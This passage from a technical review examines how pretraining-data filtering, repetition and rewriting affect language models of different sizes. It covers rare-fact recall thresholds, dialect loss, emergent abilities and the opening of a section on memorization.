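*Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers can keep a strict filter and repeat the text that passes it. The paper compares ten passes over DCLM-Baseline text with one pass over a RefinedWeb dataset that was ten times larger and included the DCLM-Baseline documents. The largest models had 12.6 billion parameters and trained on 252 billion tokens, or 20 per parameter, a common rule of thumb for the best use of compute.

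Ten passes over DCLM-Baseline text beat RefinedWeb, but only after weight decay was doubled. Weight decay pulls parameters towards zero during training, which discourages a model from memorising its text. Ten passes gave a CORE score of 0.489 with the standard weight decay and 0.523 with double that value. A single pass over ten times as much DCLM-Baseline text scored 0.550, so repetition still lowered the score. An ablation that held weight decay fixed to keep the comparison fair would have made repetition look worse than it needs to be.

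This result is compatible with the one from Mohri and colleagues because the two teams stopped training at different points. Fang and colleagues gave the looser dataset one pass. In the other study, with a pool of 10 billion tokens and a 1-billion-parameter model, the unfiltered text needed ten passes to beat the filtered text. The filtered sets in these two experiments were similar in size relative to their models, at 2 and 1.3 unique tokens per parameter, but the match is only approximate because the filters and measures of success differed. Fang and colleagues expect that, when data is much scarcer than compute, repeating RefinedWeb a few times would beat repeating DCLM-Baseline many times.

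They also found that a small sample can hide how repetitive a corpus is. When they built DCLM-Baseline from a modest number of web archive files, 33% of it was near-duplicates, and with 20 times as many files the figure was 83%. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on two samples of the full corpus. One was random, like the samples used in ordinary ablations, and contained few duplicates. For the other, they kept or dropped each group of duplicates as a whole, which preserved the repetitiveness of the full corpus. Training on the random sample gave scores of 44.4 on CORE and 42.2% on MMLU. Training on the other gave 34.1 on CORE and 25.1% on MMLU (random guessing gives 25%).

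Removing every duplicate doesn't solve the problem, because pages with many copies tended to be good. When Fang and colleagues removed near-duplicates across the whole corpus before sampling, the scores were 41.7 and 28.5%, still below those of the random sample. They got better results by setting the number of copies of each document according to its quality. In a test where text was scarce, allowing up to five copies of the best documents and fewer of the rest scored 41.2 on CORE, compared with 40.4 for repeating a selected set equally.

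Small runs can help to choose the number of passes over a specialised source if they use the same number of training tokens per parameter as the final run. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, held this ratio constant and found that the best number of passes rose only slightly with model size, so a number tuned on small models was a practical estimate for larger ones. The usual short ablation does not meet this condition because it uses fewer tokens per parameter than the final run.

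### Crossovers without repetition

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) found that the best filter became looser as training compute grew, even when no model went through its data more than once. It ranked web documents by their similarity to benchmark questions and trained over 500 models on different selections. Keeping the top 3% worked best at 10²⁰ FLOPs. The estimate for 10²³ FLOPs was the top 30%, although the main set of runs stopped at 10²². Choosing a filter with a typical 1-billion-parameter proxy, trained with about 10²⁰ FLOPs, would therefore give one far stricter than a large model needs.

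Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, ran the broadest test of whether data quality changes the shape of the loss curve. They made 23 versions of Common Crawl by filtering, deduplicating or rewriting it, and trained over 2,000 models of 100 million to 8 billion parameters, each for a single pass. For every version they fitted

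L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

which separates the effect of model size N from that of training tokens D. All five constants changed with the data, including the exponents α and β. Versions with higher exponents, whose loss falls faster, also tended to have higher values of A and B, so they started from a worse position. This is the pattern that makes curves cross, and the fitted curves crossed often.

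The standard fitting method was often unreliable. In 59% of the combinations of training and test data, it put the floor E at almost zero, which is implausible because no model can predict text perfectly. Even when training and test text came from the same source, the floor became measurable only once the fit included models of about 2 billion parameters and runs of about 5 billion tokens. Ardalani and colleagues then pulled E towards a theoretical estimate, which cut the failures to 3.3%, but the differences in exponents remained, so they are unlikely to come only from the fitting method.

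The location of a crossing is much less certain. For loss against compute, two of the published fits have the form A/C^α plus a floor. One, for text without offensive pages, has A = 3,667 and α = 0.13. The other, for pages with a high PageRank (a score based on links from other pages), has A = 1,066 and α = 0.10. Leaving the floors aside, the curves cross at

C = (3,667/1,066)^(1/0.03) ≈ 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs,

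which is less than the cost of a small ablation. If the gap between the exponents were 0.02 instead of 0.03, which rounding alone allows, the crossing would move to about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOPs, beyond the largest run in the estimate by Mohri and colleagues.

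## What rare knowledge and styles does hard filtering remove?

The crossovers described so far concern average loss and average accuracy, which change little when a filter removes almost all the text on a small subject or in a dialect rare on the web. Strict filters do remove such text, partly because of how they score pages.

### How a classifier filter scores a page

*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2025) explains how a quality classifier compares web pages with its reference set. An embedding model converts each document into a list of numbers that represents its content. The classifier uses these numbers to score each web page between 0 and 1, and developers keep the pages that score above a threshold.

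A perfect classifier would give document x the score

s(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_web(x)),

where p_ref(x) and p_web(x) are the probabilities of finding it in the reference set and on the web. A page scores well if it is much likelier in the reference set than on the web, even if it isn't typical of the reference set. Suppose an encyclopaedia-style paragraph has a p_ref of 10 and a p_web of 5 (in the same tiny units), while a worked exam answer has 4 and 0.5. The paragraph scores 0.67 and the exam answer 0.89. With a threshold of 0.8, the filter keeps the exam answer and drops the paragraph, although the paragraph is the more typical reference document.

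Nait Saada and colleagues trained 350-million-parameter models on web text filtered against several reference sets. As the filters tightened, accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, generally rose, but loss on the reference documents usually fell at first and then rose. For two of the reference sets, models trained on the most strictly filtered text predicted the reference documents worse than a model trained on unfiltered text.

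To find out why, they divided one reference set into tenths by classifier score. Stricter filtering steadily improved prediction of the top tenth, which looked least like ordinary web text and most like the ARC-Easy questions, but sharply worsened prediction of the bottom tenth. The filter had in effect selected the part of the reference set that suited the benchmark, so the benchmark score could rise while prediction of the whole set got worse.

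That selection can be useful. In another experiment, Nait Saada and colleagues used a filter to build a reference set large enough to train on directly. A model trained on that set scored 50.1%, while one trained on the 1% of web text ranked most similar to the set scored 53.8%. They still recommend using filters to remove bad text at scale rather than to isolate a tiny "golden" subset, because small high-quality sets lack diversity.

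Strict filters can remove some text that is both useful and common. When Gao tightened a filter on Common Crawl, the shares of text resembling books and biomedical abstracts eventually fell. Scores on a test built from novels and a test of biomedical questions also fell, but only at stricter settings. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) found that the DCLM classifier selected too little code and that the resulting model was weaker on code. Adding code documents chosen for variety partly fixed this weakness and gave the best overall result. Small ablations could detect the effects in both cases because they included tests of the missing material.

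### Recall depends on how many pages mention a fact

Rare facts are harder to test for than common ones. Kandpal and colleagues (2023) counted the training documents that mentioned both a question's subject and its answer, and found that models answered more accurately when there were more such documents. Larger models did better on rare facts, but all of them still did worse on these than on common facts.

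Small models may show no such difference because they recall so little. In *Anchored Decoding* (2026), a 1.8-billion-parameter model wrote biographies with uniformly low factual precision for famous and obscure people alike. Llama 3.1 70B was much more accurate about often-mentioned people than about rarely mentioned ones. The models also had different training data, so size may not explain the whole contrast.

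Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, built a test from web pages that the DCLM classifier scored low and a filter would therefore discard. They searched these pages for disagreements about facts. In one pair, one page gave Mother Teresa's birth date as 26 August 1910 and the other as 27 August. The test has 1,094 questions, each with at least two documented answers, which models had to answer from memory. Qwen3.5 models answered wrongly or gave none of the documented answers on 81% of questions at 2 billion parameters, 42% at 9 billion, 25% at 27 billion and 8.5% at 397 billion. The three strongest models, Kimi K3, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, failed on only 2% to 3%.

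The test shows that recall of obscure facts grows with model size. It doesn't show that filtering deprived the smaller models of these facts, or that the strongest models had trained on the rejected pages. Pan and colleagues kept only answers they could confirm in independent sources such as Wikipedia, so a model could have learned them elsewhere. Models were also more likely to give both accounts when more documents supported the less common one, though even the best model gave both only 52% of the time.

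A better choice of text can sometimes make up for a smaller model. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report from the Russian company Yandex, compares its 80-billion-parameter model with DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, which has 284 billion parameters. Yandex selected data by subject and emphasised knowledge useful to Russian speakers. Its model scored 86.5% on a test of Russian-language facts, compared with 83.2% for DeepSeek's. On TriviaQA, an English test, it scored 79.0%, compared with 89.4% for DeepSeek's. The models differ in many ways besides their data, so these scores are at best weak evidence for the effect of data selection.

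### An experiment with invented people

In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) controlled how often facts appeared by inventing them. They generated up to 2.56 million fictional people and gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. Each time a person appeared in the training data, five sentences stated these facts in a new order, using newly chosen templates. Because the facts were random, a model could answer correctly only by remembering them or by guessing.

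They mixed the biographies with FineWeb-Edu and trained models from scratch. To test recall, they gave a model the start of a sentence, such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is", and checked whether it completed the sentence exactly. A 70-million-parameter model trained on 32 billion tokens, with 320,000 people in the mixture, gave these results:

| Biographies' share of the training text | Approximate readings of each biography | Accuracy |
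|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 0.4% |
| 20% | 200 | 0.4% |
| 25% | 250 | 0.8% |
| 30% | 300 | 7.3% |
| 35% | 350 | 27.5% |
| 40% | 400 | 40.4% |
| 45% | 450 | 58.1% |

Random guessing would give 0.44%. At a 20% share, the model had read each biography about 200 times and recalled nothing. The figures are averages of three runs with different random seeds, and each run showed the same pattern. A 410-million-parameter model with four times as many people stayed near zero up to a 30% share and then reached about 80% at 40%.

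Model size had a similar threshold. With the share fixed, accuracy stayed near zero in the smaller models and rose above 60% once the model was large enough. Increasing the share reduced the model size needed to learn the biographies.

Longer training did not raise accuracy much at a 20% share. Gu and colleagues trained the 70-million-parameter model for 16 times as long and the 410-million-parameter model for four times as long, and accuracy stayed near zero in both. Each person appeared about 3,000 times in the smaller model's run and about 200 times in the larger one's. In further runs, the number of steps needed to reach a given accuracy first grew in proportion to 1/r as the share r fell. Below a share of about 40%, it grew much faster, at least exponentially.

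A finer score doesn't solve the problem either. The loss on the biographies showed the same sudden change, so this is a capacity effect, not a floor effect.

### Why a model with room to spare learns nothing

The 70-million-parameter model should have had enough capacity to store the biographies. Gu and colleagues cite an estimate that a well-trained model stores about two bits per parameter, which would be 140 million bits for this model. Based on the random-guess rates, the four facts other than the birth date carry about 30 bits per person, or about 10 million bits for 320,000 people.

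Their explanation is that training spends capacity wherever it reduces the total loss most. Suppose the loss on web text falls with capacity M as

F(M) = C + A/M^α.

Learning one more bit about web text then reduces the total loss by (1 − r)αA/M^(α+1), while learning one more bit about a person reduces it by rp, where p is how often that fact comes up within the biographies. A small model still has many common patterns of English to learn, so learning about web text reduces the loss more. This reduction shrinks as the model grows, until at some size learning about the biographies reduces the loss more. All the people in this experiment appear equally often, so they all become worth learning at about the same model size, and accuracy jumps.

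For a single fact, the theory gives a minimum frequency in the training text of

f_min ∝ 1/M^(α+1).

Gu and colleagues tested this with 10,000 people who appeared at different frequencies in a mixture that was 99% web text. From the loss on web text, they predicted that the minimum frequency at which a model learns a fact would fall as a power of model size, with an exponent of 1.283. They measured an exponent of 1.152, which means a model ten times as large can learn facts roughly 14 times as rare.

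Real facts appear to follow a similar rule. Gu and colleagues used Wikipedia page views as a rough measure of how often a subject appears on the web, and found that larger models in the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families could generally answer questions about less popular subjects than smaller ones could. They don't expect whole real datasets to show such a sharp jump, because real facts vary in frequency and difficulty and so cross their thresholds at different model sizes. The theory also assumes that the biographies and the web text share no information, but a real encyclopaedia overlaps heavily with the rest of the web.

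### Two corpora that tie in a small model

Suppose two corpora of 15 trillion tokens differ only in how often they state some facts about local history. Corpus A states each fact in 100 passages of about 100 tokens. A strict filter has left only 10 of those passages per fact in corpus B.

In the 70-million-parameter experiment, learning began when each biography made up about one millionth of the training text. Extending that figure with the measured exponent gives these rough thresholds:

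| Model | Passages needed per fact | Corpus A (100 passages) | Corpus B (10 passages) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | about 6,600 | Not learned | Not learned |
| 100 billion parameters | about 33 | Learned | Not learned |

These numbers illustrate how the two corpora can get the same score with a proxy model even though one would produce a much more knowledgeable large model. They shouldn't guide a real training run, because they are extrapolated far beyond the models that Gu and colleagues trained.

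A short ablation adds another reason for a tie. A random sample of 28 billion tokens from corpus A would contain, on average, 0.19 passages about a given fact, out of the 100 in the full corpus. The sample would leave out most of the local history, so even a proxy with plenty of capacity couldn't learn it.

A small model can also score higher when trained on a corpus with fewer facts. When biographies of 1.28 million people made up 20% of the text, a 410-million-parameter model scored 0.4% on questions about them. Gu and colleagues then removed half of the people at random and kept the share at 20%, so each remaining person appeared twice as often. Accuracy on questions about the original 1.28 million people rose to 37.5%. When they kept 62.5% of the people instead, each person's frequency was below the threshold again, and accuracy fell to 1.2%.

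Dropping half of the facts is the right decision for a model of that size, but it would be a mistake for a model large enough to learn about all 1.28 million people, because no model can recall random facts it has never read. Gu and colleagues therefore warn that a small model's performance on a small, specialised source may be of little or no use in predicting how well a larger model will do.

### Dialects, regions and registers

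Most of the evidence on style comes from counting what filters remove. C4's developers removed every page containing a word from a list of offensive terms. Dodge and colleagues (2021) found that this disproportionately removed pages in African American Language, the variety of English that many African Americans speak. Gururangan and colleagues (2022) found that a filter like GPT-3's gave higher scores to US high-school newspaper articles from larger schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas.

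*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) extended the count to 12 corpora. A dialect classifier labelled 0.18% of documents as African American Language in RedPajama-v2, which is relatively lightly filtered, and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu. The paper's counts for C4 imply that the word list removed about 37% of the documents with this label but only about 8% of all documents. The paper also tested 16 automatic filters for language, toxicity and quality, and 13 gave lower scores to African American Language than to the mainstream English associated with white Americans.

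However, the labels were often wrong. Human annotators, all native speakers, found features of the dialect in fewer than half of the C4 texts they checked. Many of the others were lists of search terms or rappers' names. The word list also removed many texts that the annotators considered offensive or stereotyped, as its designers had intended. Both studies show a loss from the corpus. But Deas and colleagues trained no models, and Gururangan and colleagues tested only a filter, so neither study measured how much worse a model trained on that corpus understands the people whose writing is missing.

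A filter can also reject a page because of its wording alone. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. Average scores rose under all three classifiers they tested, and 5% to 7% of the pages, depending on the classifier, went from rejected to accepted. With FineWeb-Edu's classifier, average scores rose in all 26 subject areas. Such a filter can therefore reject a rare fact because it is written informally. This experiment also measured only the filter's decisions.

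In *BERnaT*, Azurmendi, Fernandez de Landa and colleagues (2025) trained encoders, which classify text and do not generate it, on Basque. The language had no standard written form until the late 20th century. Some of the models learned from news, Wikipedia and cleaned web pages, and others learned from the same text plus social media posts and books going back to the 16th century. Adding the posts and books changed the average score over 15 tasks by −0.2 points at 51 million parameters, +0.1 at 124 million and +0.9 at 355 million.

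Azurmendi and colleagues conclude that larger models gain more from varied language. A small proxy would miss such an effect, but the evidence for it is weak. In the largest model, nearly all of the average gain comes from one task, working out which words refer to the same person or thing. The largest model trained on standard text scored 58.0 on that task, lower than the smallest model trained on standard text, while the largest model trained on both standard and non-standard text scored 69.7. Without that task, the average gain is about 0.1 points. On the six tasks that use social media, dialect or historical text, the largest model gained 0.6 points, which is a more plausible estimate of the benefit.

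### Does rewriting the web make models less varied?

Many developers now supplement filtering with synthetic rewriting, in which a language model turns web pages into new training text. In principle, rewriting could preserve facts from badly written pages, but it could also make the resulting text all sound the same.

The best evidence comes from Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*. They rewrote web pages as tables, lists of questions and answers, tutorials and math word problems, mixed the results with original web text, and trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on 21 billion tokens. Their best dataset averaged 17.2 across 12 benchmarks, compared with 13.8 for DCLM's text. The gain was large on reading comprehension and factual knowledge, but every format lowered scores on HellaSwag and PIQA, which test everyday common sense.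 Anyone who looked only at an ablation's average score would miss this decline.

Mixing in original text helped limit the damage. Models trained only on rewritten tutorials scored 12.3, while models trained on half tutorials and half original text scored 14.3. For math problems the difference was only 0.1 points, so the need for original text depends on the format.

Variety within the rewritten text may also have mattered. Among 10,000 documents rewritten by Qwen 3, 7,619 began with the same word, while SmolLM2, a model of similar size, produced 1,897 different openings. In a smaller sample, every Qwen 3 document included both a problem and a solution, but only 68% of SmolLM2's had complete solutions. Training on SmolLM2's text still produced the better model. Niklaus and colleagues attribute this to its variety, though the two sets of text may also have differed in other ways.

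Simplifying the training text may cause a similar loss. *Rethinking the Role of Text Complexity in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) tested text with less varied words and sentence structures but the same subject matter. The change did no harm after fine-tuning for particular tasks, but it lowered scores when the models received no examples or extra training. A team that tested only fine-tuned models would therefore have missed the loss. A 58-million-parameter model scored 39.1% on ARC-Easy after training on the original text and 33.6% after training on the simplified version.

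None of these experiments measured how varied the trained models' writing was. The sameness of AI-written fiction is well documented, but much of it seems to arise after pretraining. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) followed one model from its base version through successive stages of post-training and found that themes, emotional range and style narrowed. It also cites work that traces the recurring names and settings in AI stories to preference data rather than pretraining text. Every version of the model shared one pretraining corpus, so the results can't rule out an additional effect of filtering. To measure that effect, researchers would have to pretrain models on filtered and unfiltered corpora, post-train them in the same way, and compare their writing.

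Rewriting has a clearer benefit for rare facts. Gu and colleagues condensed real Wikipedia biographies into short strings containing a name, a birth date and an occupation, and added these to the original articles without raising the biographies' total share of the training text. When the strings amounted to 30% of the original articles' tokens, a 410-million-parameter model learned about 20 times as many facts. Condensing a fact raises its frequency, which can push it above the threshold.

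*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* reports that data augmentation at Yandex worked in short runs on an existing model but needed substantial revision before it helped in full-scale pretraining. This suggests caution about relying on short tests of such methods.

### The case for filtering anyway

Filtering improves the abilities that benchmarks measure without requiring more training compute. With equal compute, Niklaus and colleagues got an average score of 11.8 from the pages that FineWeb-Edu's classifier rated highest and 8.8 from those it rated lowest. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) continued training a 7-billion-parameter model on Romanian web text and got better results with filtered text than with unfiltered text. In German, where good text is scarcer than in English, *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) found that several passes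 over a small, strictly filtered set beat one pass over a larger, more loosely filtered one. The gains lasted through seven passes and also appeared after instruction tuning.

Part of the benchmark gain from filtering may come from leaked test questions. In an experiment described in *Gaperon* (2025), researchers hid 35 benchmark documents among about 100,000 samples of web text and scored them all with four quality classifiers. *Gaperon* argues from the rankings that DCLM's classifier would increase the share of leaked questions in a training set. This is a reason to check the gains on questions written after the corpus was collected, though it doesn't refute the case for filtering.

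Rejected pages can also be useful if they are rewritten first. Niklaus and colleagues replaced half of a high-quality training set with rewritten versions of low-quality pages, and the average score rose from 11.8 to 13.0. They didn't test whether the rewriting preserved rare facts.

The other defence is that a model doesn't need to memorise facts it can look up. A page filtered out of the corpus is still on the web, where a search can find the date of a local event or an obscure biography without using any of the model's capacity. Kandpal and colleagues found that giving models relevant documents made them depend less on how often a fact had appeared in training. Yandex reports that web search makes many questions on its simpler factual test much easier.

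Search helps less when an answer requires comparing several facts or distinguishing between similar ones, as many questions on Yandex's harder test do. The model has to detect that a search is needed, which is difficult if it has learned only one of two conflicting accounts and assigns it high confidence. Search is also a poor substitute for learning a dialect, because the model has to interpret the user's words before it can form a useful query.

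## Which abilities respond to data only in larger models?

Skills, like rare facts, can have size thresholds. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of tasks on which small models scored at chance and large ones did much better. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not predict it. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on adding and subtracting three-digit numbers until they reached 13 billion parameters. On MMLU, models trained with about 10²² FLOPs or less scored no better than chance, while some trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ FLOPs scored well above it.

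If abilities do appear this way, a small proxy can't show which corpus is better for them, and developers have to train larger models to find out. But the scale at which an ability appears can change. Google's PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 tasks where GPT-3, with 175 billion, and another Google model, with 137 billion, had scored near chance. Wei and colleagues name PaLM's training data, which had more code and more languages, as one possible reason. DCLM's 7-billion-parameter model later did well on MMLU with roughly a third of the compute that GPT-3 had used to beat chance.

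### Real jumps or harsh scoring?

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, blamed the scoring. Suppose the loss on each token falls smoothly with the number of parameters N, as (c/N)^a. The chance of getting one token right is then

p = exp(−(c/N)^a),

and, as in the earlier ten-step task, an answer of L tokens is entirely right with a probability of about p^L. For five tokens, raising p from 0.5 to 0.7 and then to 0.9 takes accuracy from 3% to 17% to 59%, while the average number of wrong tokens, L(1 − p), falls in even steps from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5.

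In arithmetic tests of the GPT-3 family, scores that counted wrong digits improved smoothly with model size, and a larger test set showed that even the smallest model's accuracy was above zero. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, more than 92% of the reported jumps in ability appeared under two measures, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy. If the choice of measure explains the jumps, a small ablation already contains the signal, and developers only need a better metric to detect it.

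*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, objects that some tasks, including modular arithmetic and French-English translation, still show jumps. It also criticises the formula that Schaeffer and colleagues used to detect jumps, which divides the total change in score by the typical change from one model size to the next. For four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the formula gives (0.90 − 0.05)/0.10 = 8.5, which is too low to count as a jump even though the last increase is 70 percentage points.

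Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by loss instead of size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same English-Chinese corpus and tested them about every 43 billion tokens. Models with equal loss scored about the same on 12 tasks, whatever their size. On eight tasks, scores rose from the start. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese exam benchmark, and school mathematics problems in each language), scores stayed at chance level until the loss fell to about 2.2. The threshold on the two exam benchmarks remained when they measured the probability of the correct choice, so all-or-nothing scoring can't fully explain it.

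Du and colleagues also trained 28 models of 300 million to 6 billion parameters on up to 500 billion tokens. These models stayed near chance on the same four tests, so comparing corpora by their MMLU accuracy would be pointless. Developers can use loss to judge when a proxy model is ready for a test, but not to rank corpora. Du and colleagues held the corpus, tokenizer and architecture fixed, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that models trained on different corpora can have equal loss but very different abilities.

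Chance can also produce an apparent jump. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained models on addition and tested them on longer numbers than those in training. Models that differed only in their random seed fell into separate clusters of better and worse performance, even under a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the answer. If a better corpus raised the share of successful runs from 30% to 50%, comparing one run per corpus would give the right order 35% of the time, the wrong order 15% of the time, and a tie the other 50%. Running more seeds per corpus would fix this, but using a finer metric would not.

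### Data that helps at one size and hurts at another

None of this debate directly shows that a change of data matters at one size and not at another. Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026), in *The Magic Correlations*, tested that with models of 240 million and 1 billion parameters. They built nine mixtures, each combining one of three web corpora with code and curated sources such as Wikipedia. Both sizes trained on about 50 tokens per parameter. Replacing RefinedWeb with the educational pages of FineWeb-Edu changed the base models' average accuracy as follows:

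| Type of test | Change at 240 million (points) | Change at 1 billion (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions | +2.1 | +2.5 |
| Everyday common sense | −0.9 | −0.7 |
| Meanings of words and sentences | +1.0 | −1.3 |
| Whether one statement follows from another | +5.0 | −4.4 |

The small run gave the right result for science and common sense, but it would have misled anyone choosing data for the last ability, natural language inference. The reversal persisted after SFT but was smaller. The result comes from only two model sizes, and two of the four inference tests have just 56 and 277 questions, so a few answers can noticeably move the average. It is reasonable evidence that such reversals happen, but weak evidence about which abilities they affect.

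There is less evidence on code and mathematics. In the same experiment, 1-billion-parameter models trained on mixtures with 45% code were less accurate on common sense and inference than those trained on mixtures with 25%. But the mixtures with more code also had less web text (25% instead of 65%), so the code may not have caused the drop. None of the 20 benchmarks tested programming or mathematics.

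Older studies of code mostly asked whether it improves reasoning in general, an idea that grew out of speculation about GPT-3.5. *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?* (2023) reports that a 2.6-billion-parameter model trained on text and code beat text-only models of 2.6 and 13 billion parameters on most reasoning tasks. Only one of the three models was trained on code, so the comparison can't show whether the benefit depends on model size. *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (2024) notes that another experiment removed code without controlling for the total amount of data, so any harm could have come from training on less data. The 2024 paper varies the share of code in two ways, once with total data fixed and once with the amount of ordinary language fixed.

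Wei and colleagues describe an experiment in which fine-tuning on tasks written as instructions lowered scores on new tasks for models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and raised them only in much larger models. Developers who tested only the small models would have rejected the data. Other researchers soon got similar benefits from an 11-billion-parameter model with a different architecture, so the threshold did not depend on size alone. Thresholds can also be low enough that almost any proxy model would show the benefit. For example, training on written-out intermediate steps helped with eight-digit addition in models with as few as 40 million parameters.

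### Starting with brackets instead of language

Synthetic pre-pretraining means training a model briefly on artificial sequences before it sees natural language. A common choice is strings of several kinds of brackets, in which every bracket that opens must later close. In earlier experiments, this let models learn natural language from fewer tokens, but those models had at most 1 billion parameters and usually trained on fewer than 2 billion tokens. Researchers attributed the improvement to a "grammatical prior", meaning that learning nested brackets makes nested phrases easier to learn.

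Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, trained models on brackets for 500 steps, then on 21 billion tokens of ordinary pretraining data. Across four pretraining mixtures and ten benchmarks, the average gain was 0.8 points at 500 million parameters, 1.4 at 1 billion and 1.3 at 3 billion. Training on ordinary text for those 500 steps instead changed the averages by no more than 0.4 points. After 100 billion tokens, 3-billion-parameter models still gained 1.6 points on one mixture and 1.2 on another. A 7-billion-parameter model gained 0.6 points on average during a run of 75.5 billion tokens.

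The small runs therefore correctly showed that the method works, although it produced no gain with Olmo 3's mixture at 1 or 3 billion parameters. Most configurations had only one run, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little. Code and mathematics in the data did not make the brackets redundant. When the share of mathematics in one mixture rose from 1.3% to 17%, the gain at 3 billion parameters stayed at about 2 points.

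The results did not support the grammatical explanation. On BLiMP, which tests whether a model can identify the grammatical sentence in a pair, only one of 12 comparisons showed a gain larger than its variation between checkpoints, compared with 10 of 12 for the benchmark average. Grammar results were already mixed at 500 million parameters, so model size alone can't explain this result. The new runs also used far more text and larger batches than the earlier ones, which may account for the difference.

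Yamaguchi and colleagues argue that brackets instead train a model to retrieve a specific earlier item in a sequence, since each closing bracket has to match an opening one. Models trained on brackets were better at repeating a list of nouns from earlier in a text in all 12 comparisons. Sequences from cellular automata, which have no grammar but also require looking back, raised benchmark scores by 1.2 points at 3 billion parameters. A task that required only checking whether a symbol had appeared before lowered scores by 7.2 points.

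Retrieval fits the results better than grammar does, but not perfectly. On C4, the bracket-trained model had its largest lead after 100 billion tokens, when its retrieval was slightly worse than that of the model without brackets. Someone who believed in the grammatical prior would choose a next dataset with brackets more like human language, but one such version gained only 0.9 points at 3 billion parameters, less than the plain brackets did.

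### Training on one domain after another

Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, asked whether early data makes later data harder to learn, and whether larger models avoid the problem. Their clearest evidence comes from small image classifiers trained first on images with random labels and then mostly on correctly labelled ones. Narrow networks were less accurate than matching networks that had started with correct labels, but in wide networks the gap almost disappeared. A small test would therefore have exaggerated how much data order matters for a large network.

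Their language models didn't show this pattern. They trained models with 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters, some on English first and others on code, mathematics, German or Finnish first. In the second half of training, every model got 75% English and 25% of the other text. Models that hadn't started with English had higher English loss at all three sizes, so the effect had the same direction in the smallest models as in the largest. The larger models also trained on more text, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of size.

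A simpler explanation for the higher loss is that the models that didn't start with English saw less of it. English made up only 37.5% of their training, compared with 87.5% for the models that started with it. Harwani and Zheng thought each half of training was long enough for learning to level off, but the 1-billion-parameter models read only about 1.4 billion bytes in total, very little for their size. Their remedy replaces 30% of training steps with English examples that would otherwise come later. It reduced English loss at every size, but it also raised the English share to about 56%, so better timing may explain only part of the improvement.

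### When a smoother measure recovers the signal

Smoother measures work best when a small model already gets part of an answer right. On six BIG-Bench tasks, Wei and colleagues found that small models' loss on the correct answers improved while their accuracy stayed flat. Measuring the probability of the correct answer likewise made the programming comparisons in DataDecide informative. *MobileLLM-R1* (2025) applies the idea to choosing data. It removes one source at a time and measures the change in loss on code, mathematics and general knowledge. Removing FineWeb-Edu raised loss the most in all three areas, including code and mathematics, where a developer might have expected specialised sources to matter most.

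These measures help less when the model hasn't begun to learn the skill. Measuring the probability of the correct choice didn't remove the threshold that Du and colleagues found on MMLU, and measuring loss didn't reveal any earlier learning of the invented biographies. A smoother measure also can't correct a real reversal, such as the one in natural language inference, because it could only measure the small model's preference more precisely. Lourie and colleagues cite work in which as few as 39% of tasks scaled reliably, and conclude that well-chosen metrics reduce the irregularity but don't eliminate it.

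A smooth score can also improve without any gain in skill. The Brier score adds up the squared errors in a model's probabilities, so lower is better. On four-way questions, a model that picks one answer at random with complete confidence averages 1.5, while one that gives every answer a probability of 25% scores 0.75, though neither does better than chance at identifying the right answer. A corpus that only makes a small model less confident can therefore improve its Brier score while its accuracy remains at chance.

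## Can small runs predict memorization?

Language models can repeat some of their training text word for word. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines a string s as memorized with k tokens of context if the model produces s when prompted with a k-token text p that directly precedes s in the training data. The model chooses the most likely token at each step. For example, if the training data contains "My phone number is 555-6789", the model would have to produce "555-6789" when prompted with "My phone number is".

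A model that memorizes its training text can reveal personal details or reproduce copyrighted books. It can also repeat the answers to benchmark questions that leaked into that text, which inflates its score. Developers choosing a corpus would like to find these problems before they pay for the full run.

### How memorization grows

Carlini and colleagues tested GPT-Neo models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, all trained on the Pile. They checked whether each model could reproduce the last 50 tokens of training sequences, and found that the share it reproduced rose with the logarithm of three quantities:

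- **Model size.** A tenfold increase in parameters added 19 percentage points.
- **Number of copies.** Passages with more copies in the training data were easier to extract, over a range from 2 to 900 copies.
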